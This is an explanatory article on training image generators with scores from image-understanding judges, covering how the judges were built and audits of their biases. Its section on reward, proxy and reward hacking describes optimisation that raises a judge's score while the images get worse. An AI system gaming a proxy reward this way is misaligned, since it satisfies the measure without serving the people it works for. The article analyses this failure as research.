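# Improving the look of AI-generated images with feedback from image-understanding models, and the risk of optimising for learned human preference

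## How image generators and image-understanding models work

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. An image-understanding model describes a picture, answers questions about it or gives it a score. Developers now use understanding models to improve the look of generated pictures. However, an understanding model's score only approximates what people like, so a generator trained too heavily on it can produce pictures that score well but look worse.

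In one early example, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024, *ArtAug*) gave Qwen2-VL-72B, an understanding model from Alibaba, a picture of a couple embracing by a lake, with mountains, a full moon and red flowers around them. They asked it to find places where the picture could take more detail and to describe each as something "extremely aesthetically pleasing". The model suggested snow on the peaks, ripples on the lake, lace and sequins on the woman's dress, and a moon "casting a soft, ethereal glow over the landscape". The generator then redrew the picture, applying each description to its own region, and Duan and colleagues present the new version as the better one. The suggestions reflect a taste for glow and ornament rather than correcting mistakes. Some of that taste came from the people who wrote the instruction, which listed "gorgeous clothing" and "beautiful light and shadow" as examples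 of what to add.

A judge is an image-understanding model used to criticise, select or score a generator's pictures. The base model is the generator before any improvement.

### From noise to a picture

Most current generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. Diffusion models, the older version, learn to do this from real pictures. Training gradually adds noise to a picture until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse the process, usually by predicting the noise (Yang, Cheung and Ma, 2025, *Text to Image Generation and Editing*). Flow matching, in its common form of rectified flow, takes a straight path between picture and noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, described it as not yet standard practice. By November 2026 it was the general choice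 for advanced generators, according to *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026).

The mathematics is short. Take a training picture h and an equally large array of noise, with every value drawn at random from a bell curve. The noisy picture at step t is

h_t = (1 − s)·h + s·noise

where s is the noise level at that step. At s = 0 the picture is clean, and at s = 1 only noise remains. As s rises, the mixture moves in a straight line whose direction is noise − h at every point. That direction, the velocity, is what the network has to predict. It receives h_t, s and the prompt, and training reduces the squared difference between its output v and the true noise − h, averaged over many pictures and noise levels.

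Suppose one value in h is 0.8 and the matching noise value is −0.4. At s = 0.25 the mixture is 0.5, and the correct velocity is −1.2. *Flux as a Codec* (2026) sets out how to recover both original values from the mixture and the velocity: h_t − s·v is the clean value (0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8), and h_t + (1 − s)·v is the noise (0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4). A rough version of the finished picture can therefore be computed at any point during generation, and a judge can score it.

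When someone uses the generator, there is no h to start from, so the process begins with pure noise and moves back in small steps, each time subtracting v multiplied by the step size. A single step would be enough if the velocities were exact, but many pictures are consistent with the same noise. The output with the smallest squared error is an average over all of them, so the first estimate is a blur. Each step narrows the range of possible pictures. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a generator that takes 40 steps and a faster version that gets visually comparable results in 4.

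In practice h is usually a smaller array called the latent, rather than the pixels. A separate network, an autoencoder, compresses the picture into the latent and turns the finished latent back into pixels at the end. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side 16-fold and keeps 64 numbers per position, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels goes from about 3.1 million values to about 262,000.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, which converts the words into vectors that the network receives at every step. Many generators strengthen its influence with classifier-free guidance. The network computes one velocity with the prompt and one without, and the sampler then moves further in the direction of the difference:

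v = v_without + w·(v_with − v_without), with w greater than 1

This training does not measure whether people would like the picture. The error falls as the generator gets better at imitating its training data, and large collections from the internet contain many poor photographs. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent gap between the images this objective produces and the images people find attractive, for instance in composition and texture.

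### Models that take pictures as input

The simplest relevant image-understanding model is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One of its two networks turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for a text. Radford and colleagues trained both networks on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, they compared every picture with every text, which gave over a billion combinations. Training made the vectors of the 32,768 matching pairs more similar and those of all other combinations less similar.

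The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This CLIP similarity indicates how well a new picture matches its prompt. Papers often report a rescaled value. *CLIPScore* (2021), for example, replaces negative values with zero and multiplies by 2.5, mostly to make the numbers easier to read.

CLIP has limits as a judge. Its original text network accepts at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts prompts of about a thousand. An image can also match its text without being beautiful, as a badly lit snapshot of a dog matches "a photo of a dog". But the picture vector does carry information about appearance, so developers can use human ratings to train a small scoring layer on top of it. The widely used LAION aesthetic predictor works this way.

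Multimodal language models answer in words. In a typical design, described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, and a small network merges each two-by-two block into one token in the format the language model uses for text. The language model then processes the picture tokens together with the question and generates an answer, token by token. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), newer models such as Qwen3.5 train on text, images and video together from the start.

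Such a model can also give a picture a numerical score. Xu and colleagues have their judges rate a picture from 1 to 5, then average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the probabilities are 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, the score is 4.2. This gives finer distinctions than taking the most likely whole-number rating, which helps when two pictures are almost equally good.

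Duan and colleagues reason that a model like this may have taste because language models learn from text that people wrote, and so may have absorbed what people find beautiful. This is a plausible guess, but it doesn't explain whose taste the model absorbed.

### LoRA and fusing

The generator needs further training to learn from a judge's feedback. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network, and most of those weights sit in large matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less computation. It keeps each original matrix W fixed and trains a small addition, BA, so that the network uses W + BA in place of W.

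If W is a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, it holds 9 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 3,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 3,000, so there are only 48,000 numbers to train, about half of one per cent as many. The product BA has the same shape as W but is far more constrained, because A reduces the layer's input to eight numbers and B spreads those eight over the output. B starts at zero, so the generator behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

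Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a new task needs only a low-rank change to its weights. In language tasks with GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, although the full rank was 12,288. For image generators, Xu and colleagues note that researchers have tested reward-based training mainly with LoRA, and that training all the weights at scale remains underexplored.

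The last step is fusing, in which the developer computes BA, adds it to W and stores the sum. The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the generator runs at the same speed, and subtracting BA restores the original. Multiplying BA by a factor below 1 before adding it weakens the effect. Redrawing a picture, as with the moonlit couple, takes several minutes because the generator has to run separately for every description. If a LoRA can capture what the redrawing adds, the fused generator needs neither the judge nor the extra time. DiffSynth-Studio's *FLUX Aesthetics Enhancement LoRA* is a published LoRA of this kind for the generator FLUX.1[dev].

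### Reward, proxy and reward hacking

Some methods train the generator directly to raise a judge's score, instead of redrawing the image. The terms for this come from reinforcement learning, and a restaurant can serve as an example to explain them.

A restaurant owner wants guests to enjoy their dinner. Asking every guest takes too long, so a taster marks each dish after one spoonful, and the cook's pay depends on the mark. The mark is the reward, the number the cook tries to raise. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the guests' enjoyment. At first the cook seasons more carefully, and the marks and the dinners improve together. Then the cook discovers that extra salt and butter always raise the mark for a single spoonful, and guests start leaving half their food. Over-optimisation is continuing to raise the mark after the dinners have stopped improving. Adding the extra salt and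 butter is reward hacking, because it gains reward through a flaw in the proxy without improving the dinners.

The owner might respond by docking the cook's pay according to how far the dishes have drifted from the old menu. That is roughly what a KL penalty does. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a generator it is the average, over the pictures the trained model makes, of log(p_new / p_ref), where p_new is a picture's probability under the trained model and p_ref its probability under a reference model, usually the base model. Training then maximises

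reward − β·KL

with β setting the price of moving away. For flow-matching generators, Xu and colleagues describe a simpler form, the squared difference between the velocities that the two models predict for the same noisy picture. The penalty does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a real improvement costs as much as a trick that moves the generator equally far.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all possible randomised behaviours, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. The theorem rules out a general guarantee against reward hacking, but it does not imply that a particular training run will go wrong, since a run visits only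 a small part of that set.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimisation that leaves a system with a lower true reward than the base model had. By this strict standard, there would be no reward hacking if a generator's pictures improved, peaked and then turned somewhat garish, as long as people still preferred them to the originals, though the developer should clearly have stopped earlier. Both definitions also assume that someone can measure the true reward, which for the look of a picture means asking people.

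### The older ways to better-looking pictures

Before image-understanding models could write critiques, developers had three main ways to improve the look of generated images, all of which are still used.

One way to improve a generator's images is to filter its training data. In *Playground v2.5*, Li, Kamko and colleagues (2024) used ratings from users to assemble a small, high-quality set of pictures for the final round of training a generator of the same name. They tried several candidate sets and compared the results by eye on a fixed list of prompts. In blind comparisons, users favoured the new model 4.8 times as often as SDXL, a leading open generator of the time. The figure for its predecessor was 2.5. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the curated pictures, because the team had also retrained the model from scratch with a different noise schedule and a better balance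 of picture shapes.

Qwen-Image-2.0 still relies on filtering. Its developers remove pictures whose CLIP similarity to their captions is low, and apply an aesthetic filter once training reaches higher resolutions. After 950,000 training steps, they finish with about 10,000 steps on strictly selected pictures. Duan and colleagues object that automatic filters are coarse, and that stricter selection takes a lot of work and can leave so little data that the generator overfits. Filtering also only selects from existing pictures, so it does not correct faults in the generator's own output.

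A more detailed prompt changes the picture without retraining the generator. Users learned early to append phrases such as "sharp focus, studio photo, intricate details", and language models now do the rewriting for them. The Qwen Team built their rewriter by reducing detailed captions to short, casual ones and training a model to restore the detail. They then rewarded it according to how multimodal models scored the resulting pictures, so this older method already uses feedback from image-understanding models. Rewriting gives the user less control because it can add things they didn't ask for. Duan and colleagues found that it typically changed the whole composition when they wanted only better detail. The rewriter also has to run again for every new prompt, because the generator itself isn't changed.

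The most direct method is to train on human choices. People compare two pictures for the same prompt and pick one. Developers can use these choices to train a preference model, which predicts which picture people would pick, and use its score as the reward. They can also train the generator on the pairs themselves, which is called direct preference optimisation. Either way, developers must pay for many comparisons, and Duan and colleagues cite this cost as their reason for trying a multimodal model instead of human annotators. Old comparisons may also become less useful as generators improve, because they record the faults of earlier models. An image-understanding model can assess a current generator's pictures and identify the part of each one that needs work, for the cost of the computing time.

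## Choosing the model that judges the pictures

A developer can use three kinds of model as the judge. Aesthetic regressors predict the rating people would give a picture. Preference models predict which of two pictures people would pick. General multimodal models can answer almost any question about a picture, and can return a score, a yes or no, or a written criticism. The judgments of regressors and preference models depend heavily on who rated the training pictures and what question they answered.

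### Ratings of single pictures

The best-known aesthetic regressor is the LAION predictor, a small scoring layer trained on human ratings and placed on top of CLIP. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ratings came from AVA, a collection for photographs, and Simulacra, a collection for generated pictures. Simulacra holds almost 200,000 ratings.

The annotation question was "how much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Offerman (2023) points out in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets* that no literature supports this wording as a measure of aesthetics. Someone might give a dull photograph a 9 because they love the building in it. Offerman ran five crowdsourced experiments to test whether another method worked better. Questions about aesthetic value and forced choices between two pictures performed about as well as the original question,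 and ranking performed worse. People's liking for a whole image also didn't differ significantly from their liking for its content. The samples were small and every picture showed a building, so the original question may still work poorly for portraits or fantasy scenes.

Offerman also compared the predictor's scores with people's ratings. They partly agreed, but differed at the extremes. This is a problem when the predictor is used as a judge, because training pushes the generator towards the highest scores.

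The LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so a lovely picture of a lake gets the same score whether the user asked for a lake or a red bicycle. Stable Diffusion's developers used the predictor to filter training data, where this matters less.

### Turning choices into scores

People use rating scales differently, and one person's 7 may be another's 5. Asking which of two pictures they prefer avoids the problem, but produces choices instead of numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It gives each picture a score r and assumes that the chance of choosing picture A over picture B is

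P(A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

so the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If the gap is 0, each picture has a 50% chance. If A scores 1 point more than B, exp(−1) is 0.368, and 1/1.368 gives A a 73% chance. A gap of 2 raises that to 88%.

A preference model is a network that computes r from a picture and its prompt. Training should make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product, so developers take the logarithm, which turns it into a sum, and reverse the sign to get something to reduce. For one choice, with r_w as the winner's score and r_l as the loser's, this gives

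loss = −log P(winner) = log(1 + exp(−(r_w − r_l)))

When A scores 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Each choice of A widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and each choice of B narrows it with a force of 0.73. The gap settles at 1 point when 73% of people pick A, because the forces then balance.

All five preference models described below use this loss or a close variant. Some of their papers present it as a KL divergence between the recorded choice and the predicted one, but *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two forms are equivalent. The score gap has to be on the scale used in training, which may differ from the scale of the published scores. HPSv2's published scores, for example, are CLIP similarities multiplied by 100, but its training divided the similarities by a learned constant.

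Adding 10 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a single score means nothing by itself. Annotators also compare pictures made for the same prompt, so their choices don't determine whether a good portrait should score higher than a good landscape. A developer who compares scores across prompts is relying on whatever the network happened to learn.

### Who chose, and under which instruction

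The five preference models differ in their networks, the amount of data they were trained on, and what their annotators had to do. If annotators are told to put beauty ahead of accuracy, a model trained on their choices will rank images that way too.

**ImageReward.** Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built ImageReward from BLIP, which also learned from pictures and captions, but whose text network can use the picture while processing the words. They collected 136,892 comparisons for 8,878 prompts. The annotators came from an annotation company, and 95.8% had at least a college-level education. To be hired, they had to pass a test of how closely they agreed with the researchers and the other annotators.

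The annotators followed a long document of instructions. They rated each picture from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, then ranked the four to nine pictures for that prompt. Fidelity meant being true to an object's real form, so a Spider-Man with more than two legs counted as a failure. Under the instructions, "fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment" in most cases. In borderline cases, the annotators were to consider which pictures they would "prefer to receive from AI painters".

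**PickScore** is a version of CLIP-H, a large CLIP model, that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. *Pick-a-Pic* describes how they collected the examples through a web app, giving people almost no instructions. Anyone could type a prompt, see two pictures and pick one or declare a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one. The team had also tried showing four pictures, and two pictures without a tie option, but people used the final version more and agreed with each other more often.

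These users knew what they had hoped to see, whereas paid annotators can only guess from the prompt. But the users were volunteers who had found the app through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and some were much more active than others. Wu and colleagues calculated that 34.9% of the examples came from prompts repeated more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues reduced this imbalance by giving examples from frequent prompts less weight in training.

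To make **HPSv2**, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model of the same size on a dataset of 798,090 choices, a count that includes those they kept for testing. They hired 50 people to rank pictures and 7 to check the rankings. None had specialised training in art appreciation, and 50 of the 57 were aged 35 or under. Rankers earned 20 yuan an hour and checkers 25. Each training group of four pictures had one annotator, whose ranking gave six comparisons.

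The instructions were to rank pictures by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", placing a more attractive, less distorted picture first even if its rival matched the prompt better. For a cat with two horns, for example, a good picture with elf ears instead of horns ranked above a blurry, malformed one. Accuracy to the prompt decided the ranking only when two pictures were about equally attractive. The team also had ChatGPT rewrite user prompts, because 28.5% of those in their source included "artstation", the name of an art website, and such style words would have favoured generators that had learned them.

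The **Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS)** rates pictures on separate criteria, so a developer can use it to judge aesthetics alone. For *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected judgements on 918,315 pairs of pictures from a crowdsourced team of 170 annotators and 28 inspectors. Three annotators scored both pictures in each pair from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. Aesthetics covered composition, light, colour, atmosphere and artistry, while distorted hands and faces came under detail. For the overall score, annotators combined the other three criteria with their own preferences. MPS also builds on CLIP, adding a layer that directs attention to the parts of the prompt relevant to the chosen criterion.

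For **HPSv3**, Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a multimodal language model of about seven billion parameters, and trained all of its weights. Their new dataset has 1.17 million comparisons and includes professional-looking photographs as well as generated pictures. Annotators had to weigh "detail finesse, chipping, text, artistry, aesthetics" and other qualities, then choose the picture they preferred. ("Chipping" is probably a translation error.) Their instructions also included "do not only consider the text and image correlation" and a rule to ignore image size.

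About 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40, and the largest group, 39%, was aged 21 to 30. Ma and colleagues consider this an advantage because such people know current fashion trends. To join, annotators had to give the expected answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The pairs came from a set of 600 that 20 professional artists had judged. This test probably removed careless annotators, but it would also have removed careful ones who disagreed with the artists.

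Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. The team discarded disputed pairs and trained only on those with a confidence score above 95%. This score can differ from the share of votes. In one published example, eight of nine annotators agreed and the score was 98%. They took 9.6 seconds on average to judge that pair, so annotators' choices may reflect what looks good at first glance more than what someone would want to keep looking at.

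HPSv3 reflects other people's preferences as well as those of these annotators. Its 1.5 million training pairs include 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward, 250,000 filtered pairs from HPSv2's data and 150,000 choices by users of Midjourney, a commercial generator.

### What a choice leaves out

A recorded choice doesn't show how strongly the person felt. Someone who finds A slightly better and someone who finds B hideous produce the same data point, "A won". ImageReward's annotators rated pictures from 1 to 7, but the loss uses only the order of the pictures. Zhang and colleagues reduced each annotator's pair of 1-to-5 scores to a win, a loss or a tie, so a 5 against a 1 counted the same as a 4 against a 3.

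The Bradley–Terry model recovers something like strength of preference when many people judge similar pairs, because a larger majority leads to a larger gap between the two pictures' scores. But the size of a majority depends on how many people agree, not on how strongly they feel. If everyone slightly prefers a sharper version of a picture, the gap will be large. If half the people love a picture and the other half hate it, the gap will be near zero, as it would be if nobody cared.

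Discarding disputed pairs makes this worse in one respect. It usefully removes careless answers, but it also removes the cases from which the model could learn where tastes differ. Ma and colleagues' HPSv3 also accounts for uncertainty by predicting a bell curve for each score, with a centre and a width, and averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over the curves for the two pictures being compared. A wide curve indicates uncertainty about a picture, but not whether people disagreed about it or it was hard for the model to score.

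The loss also doesn't account for who made each choice. Suppose six people in ten prefer painterly pictures and four prefer plain photographs. The model learns to score painterly pictures slightly higher. This fits the group as a whole, but the order is wrong for the four and the gap is too small for the six. Training a generator on the score would push everyone's pictures towards the painterly style.

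Undoing this requires a record of which annotator made each choice. Wu and colleagues did not keep one. Pick-a-Pic has anonymous user identifiers, which *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons, holding out 50 choices per user for testing.

### Asking a general multimodal model

A developer can use a general multimodal model as a judge without collecting people's choices between images. The developer usually asks the model for a rating, as the developers of Qwen-Image-2.0-RL do, or asks a yes/no question such as "Are the hands well formed?" and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" to get a score. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3, the score is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. A written criticism gives more information, but a person or a program has to act on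 it.

Developers have also trained multimodal models specifically to judge pictures. UnifiedReward (2025) can score one picture or compare two. RewardDance (2025) scores a picture by the probability that the model outputs "yes" when asked whether the picture is better than a reference picture. HPSv3 partly belongs in this group because it started as a general model, but it can output only a score, not an explanation.

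Krol and McCormack, in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, tested an untrained judge of this kind against one artist's taste. The artist made 1,500 comparisons to rank 100 abstract line drawings generated by their own program. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, then compared all 4,950 possible pairs. It was instructed to act as an experienced art critic and decide which drawing was "more artistic". Its ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the artist's, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

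The wording of the request strongly affected the correlation, which fell to 0.64 when the model had to choose without first describing the drawings and giving a reason. A version that reasoned for longer reached 0.76 but took 45 minutes instead of 16.

CLIP-IQA, a much simpler method, did almost as well. It checks whether a picture's CLIP vector lies closer to "good design" or "bad design", and it reached 0.79 in under a second. Neither method's top five drawings included any of the artist's five favourites. Both seem to have been good at recognising messy drawings but poor at finding the best ones, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to improve pictures that are already good.

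The artist still preferred the multimodal model, because changing the instruction had a visible effect on the drawings it favoured. With CLIP-IQA, asking for an "insect-like form" made little difference. The study covered one artist and one unusual style, so it is weak evidence of how the judges would compare on portraits or landscapes.

### Agreement with people

Ma and colleagues tested the regressor and all five preference models on four collections of human choices. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the same picture as people did.

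| Judge | HPSv3 test | HPSv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| MPS | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| LAION predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |

Random guessing would score 50%, except on Pick-a-Pic, where the scoring of ties raises it to 56.8%. The LAION predictor, which sees only the picture, does no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic, but on the HPSv2 test it beats ImageReward, which also reads the prompt. One possible explanation is that HPSv2's annotators were instructed to put beauty first, so ignoring the prompt reduces a judge's accuracy less on that test.

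Another explanation is that many of the HPSv2 pairs are easy because they compare old generators with much better ones. People agreed on 93.1% of the comparisons between GLIDE, an early generator, and Stable Diffusion 2.0, but on only 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, which are similar in quality. HPSv2's accuracy was 98.8% on the first set and 72.0% on the second. A judge used in training has to compare pictures from a single generator, which is closer to the harder case, so its overall accuracy probably overstates how useful it will be.

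HPSv3 is the strongest open judge in this comparison, leading on three of the four tests. Some of that lead comes from training on pairs from all four collections. The rest seems to need both the larger network and the new data. When Ma and colleagues trained the HPSv3 network only on HPSv2's data, it reached 66.6% on the HPSv3 test, barely above HPSv2. The smaller CLIP network reached 63.5% when trained on the new data. Combining the larger network with the new data gave 76.9%. The bell-curve version of the loss added only 0.6 points.

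Several of these judges match or beat a single person at predicting which images people prefer. On the HPSv2 test, HPSv2 scored 83.3%, while two annotators agreed 78.1% of the time. On Pick-a-Pic, PickScore scored 70.5% and human experts scored 68.0%. Kirstain et al. call this superhuman, but the experts were the team's friends and colleagues, and they didn't know what the user had in mind. A model trained on many people's choices can also predict the majority's preference better than one person with individual tastes can, but this doesn't show better taste.

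### Cost, gradients and the choice of judge

The LAION predictor and the CLIP- and BLIP-based preference models need one pass through a fairly small network for each picture. HPSv3 also needs one pass, but through a much larger network. A general model that writes out its reasons needs still more computing. Comparing every pair quickly becomes slow, since 100 pictures make 4,950 pairs. In Krol and McCormack's test, each comparison took about 0.2 seconds, or nearly 10 seconds of computing per drawing. Using half the pairs halved the computing time and lowered the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.79.

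Some training methods also need gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the score. Regressors and preference models provide them, and ImageReward used its preference model's gradients to train a generator directly. A general model can provide gradients for the probability of "yes" if its weights are available. Gradients can't pass through a written criticism in the ordinary way, because the model selects one word at a time. A model available only as an online service can't provide them either.

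A judge that doesn't provide gradients can still be used, but only with some training methods. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of methods that need only the judge's score. Some of its experiments use PickScore as the reward, so older judges are still in use even though HPSv3 is more accurate.

| Judge | Reads the prompt | Cost per picture | Gradients | Choose it for |
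|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | No | Lowest | Yes | Filtering large collections by look alone |
| ImageReward | Yes | Low | Yes | Penalising malformed or harmful pictures |
| PickScore | Yes | Low | Yes | Predicting what people choose for their own prompts |
| HPSv2 | Yes | Low | Yes | A cheap score that puts beauty ahead of accuracy |
| MPS | Yes | Low | Yes | Separate scores for beauty, detail and match with the prompt |
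| HPSv3 | Yes | Medium | Yes | The best overall agreement with people, if the larger network is affordable |
| General multimodal model | If the developer includes it | Medium for one score, high for reasons or many pairs | Only for probabilities, with open weights | Written criticism, or criteria that the developer wants to change |

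## Checking whose taste the judge has learned

A judge can agree with people on most pairs of pictures and still score one kind of picture wrongly almost every time. If that kind is rare in the test set, the errors barely lower overall accuracy. A developer can audit the judge for such faults before training by scoring pictures that differ in one known respect, such as the sex of the person shown or the amount of detail, and checking whether the scores differ when they shouldn't. Four teams have audited judges of the kinds described above and found serious faults, though not the same ones in every judge.

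### What passes the LAION filter

The earliest versions of Stable Diffusion learned from pictures selected with the LAION predictor, so the predictor's taste can shape a generator before anyone trains it on a reward. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited the predictor on three collections.

One was the LAION-Aesthetics dataset, about 1.2 billion pictures with English captions and predicted scores of at least 4.5. Researchers commonly treat 6.5 as the mark of high quality, and only about 625,000 of the pictures reach it. For words that refer to groups of people, the team calculated the pointwise mutual information,

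PMI = log( P(word and top score) / (P(word) · P(top score)) )

This value is zero if the word appears in the captions of top-scoring pictures as often as chance would predict, positive if it appears more often, and negative if it appears less often.

"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the terms and appeared in 15,706 top captions. Pictures whose captions mentioned men, Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than chance to reach the top set. "Gay" appeared in 102 top captions, "lesbian" in 20 and "non-binary" in none.

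Captions are an indirect guide to what the predictor responds to. "White" and "Latino" had the same PMI, but "white" appeared in 9,617 top captions and "Latino" in 26, probably because "white" often describes a dress or a wall. Pictures of women may also score well because more of them are carefully lit portraits. The audit can't separate these causes, but it shows which pictures a developer keeps by filtering at 6.5. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes the team at Krea, a company that makes creative image tools, who also report that the predictor is biased, with a strong preference for women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images.

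Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 pictures of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. None came from the Egyptian, Islamic, or Greek and Roman departments, or from the department that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The team describes this as an "imperial gaze", which judges art by white, western tastes. They also mention a simpler partial explanation, that the predictor favours flat pictures over photographs of objects. Their figures support this, since European sculpture and decorative arts had a median score of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

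Scoring only paintings is a cleaner test. The 81,444 works came from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly western art. Cityscapes had a median score of 5.97, compared with 4.94 for abstract paintings, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, 208 scored above 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479.

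The team used the predictor's public records to trace where this taste came from. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone, choosing its design "just from visual inspection" and weighting the training data by his own taste. About 60% of the training pictures came from AVA, a collection of photographs and votes from an English-language photo contest site. Another 34% came from Simulacra, where the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. The rest came from a little-known set of logos rated by 18 volunteers.

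The contest voters also judged each photograph against a theme. The AVA paper found that photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, and that the photographs voters disagreed about most were often unconventional. The LAION predictor learned only from the average votes, not from the themes or how much voters disagreed. It may therefore have learned to give gloomy subjects low scores, whatever the quality of the photograph.

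### Detail that the prompt doesn't mention

Judges that read the prompt can have a different fault. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that judges built on CLIP and BLIP give low scores to pictures that contain much more than the prompt describes. They trace this to how CLIP learned to match pictures with text. The information in a picture v can be split into the part it shares with the text t and the part the text leaves out:

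I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)

They then approximate the CLIP similarity as

CLIP(v,t) ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

Suppose the prompt holds 4 units of information. A plain picture shares 3 of them and adds 3 more, so it scores 3/√(4 × 6), or 0.61. A richer picture shares 3.5 units and adds 8.5, so it scores 3.5/√(4 × 12), or 0.51. The richer picture matches the prompt better but scores lower because its extra detail increases the denominator proportionally more than the numerator. The formula is only an analogy for how cosine similarity behaves, so it needs evidence.

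The team generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, once from short prompts and once from versions that a language model had enriched. With the richer prompts, the average CLIP similarity fell from 0.340 to 0.326, BLIP's matching score from 0.831 to 0.757, and ImageReward's score from 0.955 to 0.914. HPSv2 barely changed, going from 0.277 to 0.276, as did PickScore, which went from 22.03 to 22.01. The LAION predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, rose from 6.56 to 6.78. Richer prompts thus clearly lowered the scores from plain CLIP and BLIP, but had almost no effect on two of the three preference models. A flat score is still a weakness in a reward, because it doesn't push the generator to add detail.

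Ba and colleagues' replacement is the image-contained-text (ICT) score, which measures how much of the prompt the picture contains and ignores anything extra. To train it, they took 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, had a language model enrich them, and generated a new picture from each enriched prompt. Each training example then had three pictures: the one the Pick-a-Pic user rejected, the one the user chose, and the new one. The new picture's target score is always 1. The target for the chosen picture is

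C = min(CLIP similarity / θ, 1)

where θ is a threshold above which a picture counts as containing the whole prompt. The rejected picture's target follows the same formula but can't exceed the chosen picture's. A second model, called HP for "high preference", sees only the picture and learns to rank the three. Multiplying the two scores gives the combined judge, ICT-HP.

The combined judge ranked 88.8% of test pairs correctly, against 79.0% for PickScore. These averages cover three kinds of pair. In two of them, one picture came from an enriched prompt, and the team had decided in advance that this picture should win. The combined judge ranked all of those pairs correctly. On the third kind, where people had chosen between the pictures, it ranked 66.4% correctly, below PickScore's 74.8%. Its higher average therefore mostly shows that it learned the ranking its developers gave it.

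A test with people is more convincing. The team used each judge to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and ten annotators compared the resulting images on 300 prompts. They chose the version trained with ICT-HP over the base model 67.3% of the time, and over the version trained with PickScore 71.4% of the time. So the judge whose scores matched people's choices less often on ordinary pairs produced the better generator. One likely reason is that the Pick-a-Pic pictures come from older, weaker generators, whose main difficulty was still matching the prompt. An audit should use pictures at least as good as those the generator already makes.

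### Attractive faces

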